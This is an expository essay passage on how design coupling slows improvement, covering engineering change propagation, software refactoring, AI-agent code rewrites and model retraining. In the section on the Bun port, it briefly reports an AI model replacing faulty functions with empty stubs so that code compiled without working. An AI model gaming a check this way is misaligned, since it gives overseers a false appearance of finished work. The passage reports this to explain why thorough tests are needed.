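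The result fits the theory, but a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. The word count is also a rough measure of coupling. Aircraft, power transmission and flywheels had the highest counts, which is plausible, but CT and MRI scanners had some of the lowest, even though Basnet and Magee describe an MRI machine as complex. The count may partly reflect how often a technology breaks down or causes damage. It also averages over a whole technology, whereas the long-run rate in the original model depends on the worst bottleneck.

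Miniaturisation could also explain some of the correlation. Chips improve as their components shrink, and Whitney's argument implies that chips are also easier to decouple than power machinery. Basnet and Magee's theory includes the effect of shrinking, but their test does not control for it.

Other properties of patents predict improvement better. Christopher Benson and Magee found a correlation of 0.76 between a technology's improvement rate and the average number of citations its patents received in their first three years. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, they warn against concluding that the citations cause the faster progress.

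Research on energy technologies supports the same conclusion as the word counts. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt reviewed published learning rates, the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of production or installed capacity. They attribute lower rates to more complex designs and a greater need to customize the technology for each site. In an interview with David Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested judging complexity by whether upgrading one component requires changes to many others. A phone can take a larger battery of the same voltage without other changes, but lengthening a wind turbine's blades without changing other parts can eventually make it fall apart.

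This evidence cannot separate the effect of coupling between parts from the effects of other differences between technologies. Nuclear plants, for instance, are more complex than solar panels, but they are also large, customised and rarely built, while solar panels are standardised and mass-produced. Engineers therefore get few chances to try anything new in a nuclear plant.

Complexity in manufacturing may even speed up improvement. Schmidt told Roberts that unpublished work suggested high learning rates need some complexity, because a solar panel takes hundreds of production steps that can each be improved, whereas a stone axe takes perhaps five. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) found that the more complex processes in battery production, such as cathode synthesis, tended to have higher learning rates. Extra steps do not speed up improvement in the McNerney model, but every cost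 in that model can fall towards zero. Real steps may have a minimum cost, in which case a process with more steps has more room to improve.

Learning rates also change over time. They rose in 35 of 49 cases as technologies moved from their formative phase to accelerating growth, according to data compiled in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, by Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues. This rules out a constant exponent for those cases but doesn't rule out the model, in which costs fall slowly at first and then approach the power law. Designs may also have become less coupled as they matured.

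Frenken suggested testing the theory by having people solve problems of varying complexity. The closest experiment appears to be *Effects of product complexity on human learning in assembly and disassembly operations*, in which Verna, Genta and Galetto studied people assembling and taking apart products. As the products' architecture became more complex, people's learning about quality fell more than proportionally. But they were learning to build a fixed design, not to improve one.

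### An early application to self-improving AI

The 2011 paper soon prompted a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The post *The greater a technology’s complexity, the more slowly it improves?* asked whether the result also applies to intelligence, and whether a gain in intelligence would be worth the time and computation needed to find it. One commenter objected, much as Yudkowsky had argued, that an AI's "brain" grows with the task. Another replied that enlarging the brain is itself a complicated problem. A third asked how much modular design could reduce the slowdown.

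The model can show how much the growing brain would help. Suppose γ = 1 and the cost measures an AI's shortcomings. If the AI can make twice as many attempts per day each time the cost halves, then at d = 3 each halving multiplies the total time by 4, instead of 8 at a constant rate of attempts. At d = 10, each halving still multiplies the total time by 512, instead of 1,024. For every halving to take the same time, the AI would have to become 8 times faster with each one at d = 3, and 1,024 times faster at d = 10. Progress would accelerate if the AI's speed grew by more than that.

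These figures assume the AI only makes more random attempts. It would need less extra speed if it also got better at predicting which changes work or at separating the parts of its design, and more if the parts of its successors became more tightly coupled.

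## How one engineering change forces others

In the McNerney model, a designer who redraws a group of parts keeps the new versions only if the group's total cost falls. Engineers on a real project often have less choice, because a customer asks for a new feature or a test reveals a fault. Altering one part then means altering others until the whole design works again, which engineers call change propagation. It also comes from coupling, but it leads to extra work instead of failed attempts.

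### Two changes to a helicopter

Eckert, Clarkson and Earl (2005), in *Predictability of Change in Engineering*, describe a case at the British manufacturer Westland Helicopters. A new military version of its EH101 needed troop seats inside the fuselage and a large sensor on the outside. The fuselage could have carried the extra weight of either, but not both, so the engineers had to reinforce it. The reinforcement took up space inside and upset the helicopter's balance. To restore the balance, they had to move other parts, and after each move they had to check the geometry again and sometimes reroute cables or pipes. The work was very costly, but Westland's contract required both changes.

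Different teams handled the seats and the sensor, and each change looked acceptable on its own. But both changes counted toward the same limit, the weight that the fuselage could carry. A list of which parts touch each other would not have revealed the problem.

The side effects of an engineering change resemble pleiotropy, but Westland's engineers could leave the design unbalanced on paper while they worked on the other parts. Design therefore escapes the evolutionary constraint that every intermediate step must work, although all the repairs still take work.

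### Mapping the connections

Engineers often record coupling in a design structure matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each part. A mark in row A and column B means part B affects part A. The same kind of table can show how design tasks depend on one another. Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993) used it in *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* to look for better ways to order the tasks.

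*Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration* (Smith and Eppinger, 1995) describes a simplified camera project that shows the limits of reordering tasks. Engineers can set the specifications first, then choose a concept, then design the lens. But the shutter, viewfinder, body and film mechanism all depend on one another, so no order gives every designer the necessary information at the start. The designers have to make assumptions and revise their work when these turn out to be wrong.

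The change prediction method adds numbers to the matrix. The engineer John Clarkson and colleagues developed it after Westland asked for a tool for managing design changes. *Predicting change propagation in complex design* (2001) reports the case study behind it. For each direct connection, engineers estimate the likelihood that a change to one part will force a change to the other, and the impact, or how much redesign that would take. The method then combines the estimates along every path through the design.

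Westland had to change the tail of one helicopter after adding a heavy radar at the front. Suppose a new radar has a 20% chance of forcing a change to the tail directly and a 50% chance of forcing a change to the fuselage. If the fuselage changes, there is a 60% chance that the tail must change too. The chance of a tail change through the fuselage is therefore 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If the two paths are independent, the chance that at least one of them forces a tail change is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%, more than twice the direct chance. If changing the tail means redoing half of its design, the risk (likelihood times impact) is 0.44 × 0.5, or 0.22.

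The number of paths grows very quickly with the number of parts. If 10 parts all affect one another, there are 109,601 paths from one given part to another that visit no part twice. With 20 parts, there are about 17 quadrillion. The method can estimate the result by random simulation instead of following every path, but engineers still have to describe the product in broad terms to fit it into a usable matrix. Eckert and colleagues say it gives only a rough idea of how changes will spread. This is enough to help engineers price a bid or decide which colleagues to consult about a change.

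The predictions also depend on what engineers know about the connections. Westland expected its deputy chief engineers to have the best overview of their teams, and they understood 50% to 70% of a helicopter in detail. At a diesel engine company, engineers replaced a metal temperature sensor with a cheaper plastic one. They forgot that the metal had also provided the electrical earth for a neighbouring component, and found out when the prototype engine failed.

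### When rework dies out

Suppose that each change triggers m further changes on average. One initial change then leads to m changes in the next generation, m² in the one after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the initial change, is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

The total is 2 at m = 0.5 and 10 at m = 0.9, and it grows without limit as m approaches 1. A small increase in coupling adds more to the total when m is already high. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20.

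Smith and Eppinger's model allows tasks to differ in how much rework they cause. Each entry aᵢⱼ in a matrix A gives the rework that one unit of work on task j creates for task i. If the list uₜ gives the work to be done on each task at stage t, the next stage requires

uₜ₊₁ = Auₜ.

Adding up all the stages gives (I − A)⁻¹u₀, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The total is finite only if the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1. In this model, that eigenvalue is the factor by which rework grows or shrinks per stage in the long run.

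Suppose each unit of work on the fuselage creates 0.4 units of rework on the cabin layout, and each unit of work on the layout creates 0.2 units of rework on the fuselage. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these rework rates is about 0.28. By the end, the engineers will have done 1.30 times the original work on the fuselage and 1.52 times on the layout.

A project may never finish even if its average task creates little rework. For example, 98 of a project's 100 tasks might create none. Of the other two, each unit of work on the first might create 0.9 units for the second, and each unit on the second 1.2 units for the first. The average task would create only 0.021 units of rework per unit of work, but each round trip between these two would multiply their rework by 1.08, so it would keep growing. Smith and Eppinger interpret such a case as one where the specifications have no feasible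 solution, or where the designers will not compromise. They consider it unlikely in routine design, where a team produces a new variation of a familiar product.

Project size matters if every task affects every other. When each of n tasks creates 0.05 units of rework for each of the others, the largest eigenvalue is 0.05(n − 1):

| Number of tasks | Largest eigenvalue | Total work, relative to doing each task once |
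|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 19 | 0.9 | 10 times |
| 20 | 0.95 | 20 times |
| 21 | 1 | No limit |

If each task affects only ten others, the eigenvalue stays at 0.5 however large the project becomes. As with the exponent in the McNerney model, adding parts does much less harm than increasing the number of other parts that each one affects.

The model assumes that teams work on all the coupled tasks at once and that the amounts of rework in A never change. It measures how much work remains but doesn't include the direction of each change, which matters in practice because teams can overcorrect. Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier (2003), in *Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects*, modelled teams that each design one component whose performance depends on the other components. In their model, the design under some conditions oscillates or moves towards poor solutions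 instead of settling.

An example shows why larger projects are more prone to this. Suppose that a design is 10 kg too heavy, and every team responds to the latest weight report by correcting one fifth of the error. Five teams remove 2 kg each, which solves the problem. Ten teams remove 20 kg, which leaves the design 10 kg below its target. They then add 20 kg of other features to use the spare weight, and the cycle repeats forever. With 15 teams, the error doubles in every round.

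The ten teams could avoid this by taking turns and reporting each change immediately. Each would then remove a fifth of the remaining excess, leaving only 1.1 kg after all ten had acted. Immediate communication is one of the remedies that Mihm and colleagues derive from their model, along with dividing the design into modules and sharing preliminary information. But taking turns is slower than working in parallel, which companies do to save time. Loch, Mihm and Huchzermeier (2003) note in a companion paper, *Concurrent Engineering and Design Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects*, that parallel work makes coordination harder.

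### What 41,500 change requests show

Researchers can rarely measure change propagation directly, because companies seldom revisit their change records after a project ends. One exception is a large sensor system with 46 subsystems, whose developers logged about 41,500 change requests over eight years. The system reused much of its hardware from an earlier one but needed mostly new software. Giffin analysed the change requests in *Change propagation in large technical systems* (2007), and later studies used them again.

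One of these, *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems*, found that the developers carried out only 48.2% of the proposed changes. Activity came in waves, as earlier research had predicted, but it peaked later than expected, when subsystem integration and functional testing revealed the need for rework.

Pasqual (2010), in *Multilayer Network Modeling of Change Propagation for Engineering Change Management*, traced which engineering change requests had led to others. Of 41,551 requests, 36,184 had no recorded earlier request that triggered them. More than nine in ten of these led to no further requests. The other 3,032 led, directly or indirectly, to the remaining 5,367. Only five chains reached five generations, and none went further.

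These figures give an average of 5,367/41,551, or about 0.13, further requests per request, so each initial request led to a total of about 1.15 requests, including itself. This low average is enough to explain why the chains were short. At that rate, we would expect only about one fifth-generation request from 36,184 initial requests.

The records may miss some propagation. Developers also linked requests that were related but had no common parent, and these links joined 2,566 requests into one network. Treating every network of linked requests as the result of one initial change raises m to about 0.29 and the average total to 1.4. Unrecorded links would raise both further, but they would have to be very common to bring m close to 1.

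In these data, propagation stayed far below the level at which rework never ends, but engineers who could plan ahead still discovered much of the coupling only when they put the system together. Late discovery can be expensive even when m is low, because m counts changes, not their cost. Suppose a change costs ten times as much during testing as during early design. If a tenth of changes come during testing and the rest during early design, the late ones account for more than half of the total cost. Pasqual describes how the engine maker Pratt & Whitney overlooked an interface and had to take apart, redesign and rebuild several test engines. The redesign added an estimated 1% to 2% to the cost of the development programme.

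The engineers' map of the interfaces between the sensor system's areas only partly predicted where changes would spread. Changes spread between about 38% of the pairs of areas with a direct interface on the map and 12% of the pairs without one. Because far more pairs had no interface, they made up about half of all the pairs where changes spread. Of the individual cases of propagation, 22% skipped at least one intermediate area.

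A lead systems engineer explained that the incomplete map was only part of the reason for this. Under time pressure, engineers sometimes violated the system's intended structure to get a quick solution, for example by adding a setting to a shared file that their area was not supposed to use. These shortcuts, a source of what programmers call technical debt, can create new coupling after the designers have planned the structure.

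Propagation may be more common in other kinds of system. Engineers at Westland told researchers that a change to a helicopter rarely occurs alone, though it usually spreads no further than four generations. Pasqual suggests that the sensor system had less propagation partly because about 80% of its changes were small. A single project also cannot show whether m rises as systems become more complex. In this project, areas with more interfaces tended to be involved in more propagation, but the correlation was only 0.4.

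### How engineers limit propagation

Some of the stability in these records comes from deliberate effort. Most simply, engineers can reject a change, as they often did in this project, although reviewing a proposal takes time even if they reject it. They can also limit how far accepted changes spread.

Engineers can limit how far a change spreads by fixing the interfaces between parts. If two teams agree on the position of the mounting points, the voltage and the format of any data that passes between their parts, each can redesign its own side without affecting the other. This works only for the connections the agreement covers. A plastic temperature sensor can do the main job of the metal one it replaces and still cause a failure if nobody accounted for the metal sensor's earthing connection.

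Engineers also freeze whole parts, often because these take a long time to order or because many other parts depend on them. Changes can't reach a frozen part, so designers have to solve problems elsewhere in the design. According to Eckert and colleagues, this often leads to highly innovative solutions, which one car designer called "emergency innovation". A freeze can also rule out the easiest solution, and makes mistakes in the frozen part expensive to correct.

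Modular design applies the same idea to the whole product by grouping closely connected parts and limiting the connections between groups. In the sensor system, a buffer component protected the hardware from almost all propagated changes. But a module may need its own supports, casing or connectors, whereas one part could do several jobs in an integrated design. The EH101's designers avoided a modular structure largely because of the added weight. Modules would also still have affected one another through balance and vibration, which depend on the whole aircraft.

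The cost is harder to justify when a company makes few copies of a product. Cambridge Advanced Modeller's *Change prediction for an EH101 helicopter* explains that military helicopters often need fewer than 30 identical subsystems, and that Westland could not make the EH101 fully modular at a reasonable cost. A single change to a Westland helicopter could cost up to $80,000. If a buffer costs $500,000 to design and saves $80,000 each time it stops a change from spreading, it pays for itself only the seventh time. Designers must estimate in advance how often that will happen, and they may put the buffer in the wrong place.

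The other main measure is to build in margins, which are spare capacity such as extra strength, space or electrical power. *Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products*, based on case studies in an aerospace company and a car company, identifies insufficient margins between coupled parts as one of the main conditions under which changes spread. Suppose a fuselage can carry 100 kg more than it needs to. A 60 kg sensor uses part of the margin without forcing any other change. If the engineers then add seats weighing another 60 kg, they have to reinforce the fuselage. Margins have a drawback even when unused, because a stronger fuselage is heavier on every flight.

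Margins also make past success a poor guide to future changes. A part with plenty of spare capacity absorbs changes, but as successive changes use it up, the part starts to pass them on and may eventually cause more changes than it receives. So m can rise over a product's life even if its parts and connections stay the same. The EH101's margins shrank this way from version to version. Westland did not record them in its computer models or drawings, so it relied on designers to remember how much margin was left and tell one another.

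## Refactoring and rewriting code

Fixed interfaces and spare margins limit how far a change spreads through a machine, but engineers usually choose them before building the machine. Programmers can reorganise software more easily after it works, by refactoring it.

Natural selection has no equivalent of refactoring. The nerve that controls a mammal's voice box runs from the brain down into the chest, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up the neck. In a giraffe, the detour adds several metres. A shorter route would probably require several changes in how the embryo develops, and an embryo with only some of them might not survive. Even when a reorganisation is harmless, selection doesn't favour it if its only benefit is to make future adaptation easier. It could spread by chance, but in a population of 10,000 animals with two copies of each gene, a given neutral mutation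 has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading to the whole population. Lineages that adapt easily may outlast others, but this pressure is weak and slow.

Engineers can do extra work now for a benefit that comes later. Suppose every change to a program makes the next one take 1% more work. The 100th change then takes 2.7 times as much work as the first, and the 300th about 20 times. If the team can prevent this increase by doing 20% more work on every change, it comes out ahead by the 37th change and does about 80% less work in total over 300 changes. A process that responded only to immediate benefits would never do the extra work, because the first change is easier without it.

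### Modules that hide decisions

In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas compared two designs for a program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, rotates each one so that every word comes first in turn, and sorts the results alphabetically. The obvious design has a module for each step, and they all read the stored text directly, so a programmer who changes how the text is stored has to change every module. Parnas's alternative puts storage in its own module, and the other modules get characters by calling it, so a programmer can change the storage format by editing only that module.

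Parnas concluded that each module should hide a design decision that is likely to change. In the McNerney model, this would reduce the number of parts that have to change together. Hiding decisions this way works only if the designer correctly guesses which ones will change. The extra calls between modules can also slow the program down.

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had made a more general argument in 1962. Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart at any interruption. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of those into a larger unit, and combines ten of the larger units into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long per watch. (Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000.)

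Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other subsystems affect it only through their overall behaviour. Simon thought evolution favours such systems because they can form from stable intermediate forms. Evolution can therefore produce modules, even though it can't plan a reorganisation.

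### Why software becomes harder to change

Meir Lehman and László Belady studied successive releases of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system, in the 1970s. The number of modules grew linearly, but the number affected by each release grew exponentially. Beginning in 1974, Lehman proposed laws of software evolution. The first two are that a program in use must keep changing or become less useful, and that its complexity rises as it changes unless people work to reduce it.

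That exception makes the second law hard to test, since a program that stays manageable may have had enough maintenance. Linux is a possible example. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found in 2000 that its growth had sped up over time, although rising complexity should have slowed it. Much of the new code consisted of device drivers, which depend little on one another.

Deliberate reorganisation can reduce coupling substantially. Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin (2006) studied Mozilla, the open-source successor to Netscape's web browser. They measured the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or indirectly. A redesign in 1998 cut this share from about 17% to under 3%. But Netscape also rewrote much of the browser and went nearly three years without a major release. The programmer Joel Spolsky called the rewrite the worst strategic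 mistake a software company can make.

Machine-learning systems are harder to divide into modules. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in 2015 that in such systems "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model estimates temperature from two equally noisy thermometers, so the best estimate gives each a weight of 0.5. If an engineer replaces one with a thermometer whose errors have a quarter of the variance, the best weights become 0.8 for the new thermometer and 0.2 for the old one. Improving one input therefore changes how the model should use the other.

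Hiding a decision inside a module doesn't prevent this, because the model depends on the statistical properties of its inputs as well as their format. Sculley and colleagues applied the principle to inputs, training settings and the choice of data. They also described systems in which one model corrects the errors of another. Improving the model being corrected can make the whole system worse, because the correcting model still adjusts for errors that no longer occur.

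### The rewrites of 2026

AI agents have made it much cheaper to rewrite large programs. The most detailed example is Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, supervising up to 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at a time. The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year by hand. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

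Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust and tried it on three files. Claude then translated all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for bugs in it. None of the first full draft worked, and fixing one structural problem revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. Natural selection would have eliminated an intermediate that didn't work, but the old version of Bun remained in use while Claude repaired the new one.

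GitHub took a more gradual approach to rewriting the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has over 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. AI usage cost around $120,000, and Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the project, spent roughly three weeks on it. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, and he writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite this size was not affordable before agents.

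The team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases during the migration. It used an interface that let the old and new code work together, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Like evolution, GitHub kept every intermediate version working, but it had planned the end result. The figure of one engineer is somewhat misleading. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages, though no human read all 800,000 lines.

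### Why a port is easier to check than a redesign

Both projects ported an existing program to another language. In a port, engineers can settle most questions about what the new program should do by running the old one. Bun also had tests written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all platforms, without skipping or deleting any.

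Agents need such checks because they may satisfy an instruction without achieving its purpose. When Sumner asked Claude to make the code compile, it began replacing faulty functions with empty ones. The empty functions compiled, but any test that used them would have failed.

Most projects lack tests like Bun's. Anthropic recommends identifying the tests that depend only on external behaviour, rewriting them to run on both versions, and confirming that they pass on the original and fail on a deliberately broken copy. Developers can sometimes compare the two versions' outputs directly. A developer quoted by Willison (2026) used agents to translate a parser and compiler from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, and verified that both versions produced identical output.

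Rewritten code is also easier to check when its structure is similar to the original's, because reviewers can compare the two versions piece by piece. The developers of TypeScript chose to port it to the language Go partly because Go code could closely resemble the original (Ryan Cavanaugh, quoted in Willison, 2025).

Bun's port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that updated a list of files sat inside a debugging check. Zig ran that line in every version of the program, but Rust removed the whole check from release versions, which broke automatic reloading for some projects.

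A new design has no reference of this kind. Engineer's Codex points out that developers of a new product may not know how it should behave, or whether a given feature should exist, until they try it. Even when developers know the desired behaviour, tests do not measure how easy the program will be to change. Parnas's two index programs produce the same output, so both would pass the same tests of that output.

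### Code that agents extend repeatedly

Agents do much worse when they have to design a program and then extend it without seeing the tests. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and its own earlier code. No agent completed a whole problem, and the best one passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages.

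The researchers also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than 10 independent paths. They calculate each function's complexity by multiplying its number of paths by the square root of its number of lines. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which scores 200, and ten functions with 2 paths and 25 lines each, which score 100 in total. Its erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

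Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 open-source projects. It rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. The average cost of a stage rose by a factor of 2.2 from the first to the last. But later stages may simply be harder, and the benchmark has no comparison in which agents extend clean code.

Asking models for better code helped mainly at the start. Instructions to avoid wordy and over-engineered code lowered average erosion by 34% to 58% in three models, but code quality still usually declined from stage to stage. The instructions lowered the share of stages passed in two of the three models and did not improve it in the third.

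In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own code.

Most of the damage came from earlier mistakes. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed tests for previous changes. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and did not already solve the next task, agents scored 2.7 points higher on their own code than on the developers' (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). So when the agents' code worked, it was not measurably harder to extend. But the agents never saw the tests. Developers who add tests with every change would catch some of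 these mistakes before they accumulate.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that agents did worse when working on agent-written code than on human code, even when the agent-written code passed the existing tests. This happened in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a drop of up to 13.1 points. The average drop was 8.2 points on refactoring tasks and 4.1 on bug fixes. Standard complexity measures mostly did not explain the difference. Subtle changes in how the code handled errors and checked its inputs were among the better predictors.

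The results may differ because the tasks differed in size. The typical change in Pan and colleagues' study altered 17 lines in one file, while Patel and colleagues saw some of their largest drops on longer changes across several files. Both results suggest that lost behaviour does more harm than tangled structure, at least over two or three changes. Neither study lasted long enough to test Lehman's law properly.

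Evidence from real projects covers longer periods but is harder to interpret. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* found that after projects adopted coding agents, cognitive complexity (a score for how hard code is to follow) rose by about 39% and warnings from automated code checkers rose by about 18%. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), complexity rose by 53% in projects without written instructions for their agents and by 27% in projects with them. More disciplined teams may be more likely to write instructions, so this doesn't show that the instructions caused the difference. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, found that accumulated problems later slowed development.

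OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a more encouraging case, a product that three engineers began in an empty repository, with agents writing the code. After five months it had about a million lines, and the number of changes per engineer per day had risen. This is evidence against a rapid slowdown, though the number of changes does not measure their difficulty or usefulness.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people make almost nine in ten of the commits that later modify agent-written code. Experiments in which agents maintain their own code therefore test a practice that is still uncommon.

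### Whether rewriting removes complexity

A faithful port keeps most of the old program's complexity. If changing a file format requires edits in ten places in the old program, it will require edits in the same ten places in the new one. Sumner kept Bun's architecture so that the team could still maintain it, and left much of the refactoring for later. The port also reproduced an indexing error from the Zig code, which became a problem only when a placeholder in the new version made it reachable.

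But the new language removed some coupling. Zig programmers had to write the cleanup at every place that used memory, whereas Rust lets them define it once for each type of data and the compiler applies it everywhere. This resembles Parnas's principle of keeping a decision in one module. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Sumner says an earlier attempt to fix the memory leaks in Zig was abandoned partly because the language lacked this feature. Claude also had to untangle circular dependencies to divide the program into about 100 separately compiled parts.

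The long-run benefit of a rewrite depends on whether it reduces the effort per change once or slows the growth of that effort. Suppose a port halves the effort each change takes, but that effort still grows by 1% with every change. It returns to its old level after 70 changes. A redesign that instead halves the growth rate saves little at first, but its advantage keeps increasing. Teams could also port their programs repeatedly, but a second port that keeps the same structure may gain little.

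Cheap rewriting also makes redesign cheaper, since a team with good tests can try several structures and discard the ones that fail. Choosing among the rest is harder, because the benefits of a better structure appear only when the code is changed later. The two large ports each cost about 15 cents in AI usage per line of new code. If that price held at any size, the cost of porting would grow only in proportion to the program. Two projects are too few to establish this, especially since they were similar in size. The cost of a redesign may grow faster than the program, because its designers have to work out again how the parts fit together.

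Rewriting the code of a machine-learning system does not remove another kind of coupling, between the code and the trained model's weights. If the new code rounds one input differently, the weights may no longer suit it, and adjusting them takes further training.

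## Retraining a model from scratch

Developers can also replace the weights by retraining the model from scratch, which means setting every parameter to a new random value and running all of training again. This discards everything in the old weights, including compromises that built up as the training goals changed, such as neurons that still process an input nobody uses. The developers keep the data, the code, the training recipe (the network's layout, its settings and the order of the training stages) and whatever they learned from the old model's faults.

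A lineage of organisms cannot restart this way. Every animal grows a new body from a single cell, but it does so using a copy of its parents' genes, which are the lineage's main record of past adaptations. A lineage that lost those genes would have to evolve again. AI developers keep their record outside the weights, so if they discard the weights, one training run can restore most of what was lost. The closest match to the genes is the training recipe, which also passes from one generation to the next.

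### OpenAI Five and its replacement

The clearest comparison between altering a model and restarting comes from OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the system for ten months while the game and the researchers' plans kept changing. Restarting after every change would have cost too much, so the researchers altered the network and continued training, which they called surgery. They performed more than twenty surgeries and made many other attempts that failed. One surgery increased the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters.

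Each surgery aimed to leave the model's skill unchanged. To add neurons to a layer, for example, the researchers gave the incoming weights random values and set the outgoing weights to zero. The new neurons had no effect on the rest of the network at first, but training could change the outgoing weights if the neurons proved useful.

This requirement ruled out most surgeries that would have removed something, so the model kept obsolete inputs, which the researchers set to constants. New abilities could also cause trouble. When the model first took control of "buyback", which returns a dead hero to the game, it used the action badly and began to adapt its whole strategy to games full of such mistakes. The researchers then introduced the action gradually, so that the model never lost much skill.

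After the championship, the researchers trained a new model, Rerun, from scratch with the final setup. Training took two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. The original model had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days by the time of the championship match. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of the original and was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

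Berner and colleagues estimate that the project would have taken 40 months instead of 10 if they had restarted after each of twenty major surgeries, though they would probably have made fewer changes. If each restart had used as much compute as Rerun, the twenty restarts would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days. Training with surgeries and restarting once at the end used less than 1,000 in total. Developers can therefore avoid most of the extra compute by restarting only after many changes.

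The computation figures cover only the updating of the weights, which was about 30% of the cost. They also exclude failed experiments, and Berner and colleagues advise particular caution with the original's figure. Rerun's low figure is also somewhat misleading, because the researchers needed the first ten months to find its setup. The original levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached, which suggests that its old weights limited it. But the original had trained on the final version of the game for only 17 days, and there was only one run of each kind.

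### Why old weights can hold a model back

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found the same problem in a much simpler setting. They trained an image classifier on a random half of a dataset until it stopped improving, then continued on the full set (a warm start). They also trained the same kind of network on the full set from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network did worse on new images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the warm-started network reached 51.7% accuracy with plain gradient descent, compared with 56.2% for the network trained from scratch. With the Adam training method, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%.

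The task never changed, so conflicting goals cannot explain the difference. Logistic regression, a simpler method, lost at most 0.9 points in the same tests. This makes sense because its loss is convex, so gradient descent moves toward the same minimum value from any starting point.

Some combinations of settings closed the gap for neural networks, but training then took about as long as training from scratch. The final weights also had little in common with the starting ones, so the network had in effect started again.

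Part of the explanation may be an imbalance between old and new data. The network already fits the old images, so they produce small gradients, and the new images dominate the early updates. Ash and Adams's remedy, shrink and perturb, replaces each weight θ with

λθ + noise,

where λ is between 0 and 1. In a simple five-layer network without offsets, λ = 0.6 multiplies the final scores by 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. If the network preferred one of two labels by a score of 10, its confidence falls from over 99.99% to about 69%, but it still picks the same label. The old images then produce substantial gradients again. In a test that supplied images 1,000 at a time, this value of λ matched the accuracy of fresh starts and needed much less training time.

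The researchers left out standard techniques that raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 90%, so these networks were far from the best available. Warm starts often helped when the second dataset was small. This is consistent with the success of fine-tuning, which usually uses much less data than pretraining.

Long sequences of changes can do more damage. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in turn, each to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. They tested the networks only on the current task, so catastrophic forgetting did not affect the scores. Accuracy was as high as 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks did little better than a linear classifier, and some did worse. The researchers call this decline loss of plasticity.

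In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, with five new kinds added at a time. At first it was more accurate than networks that the researchers retrained from scratch on the same objects. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

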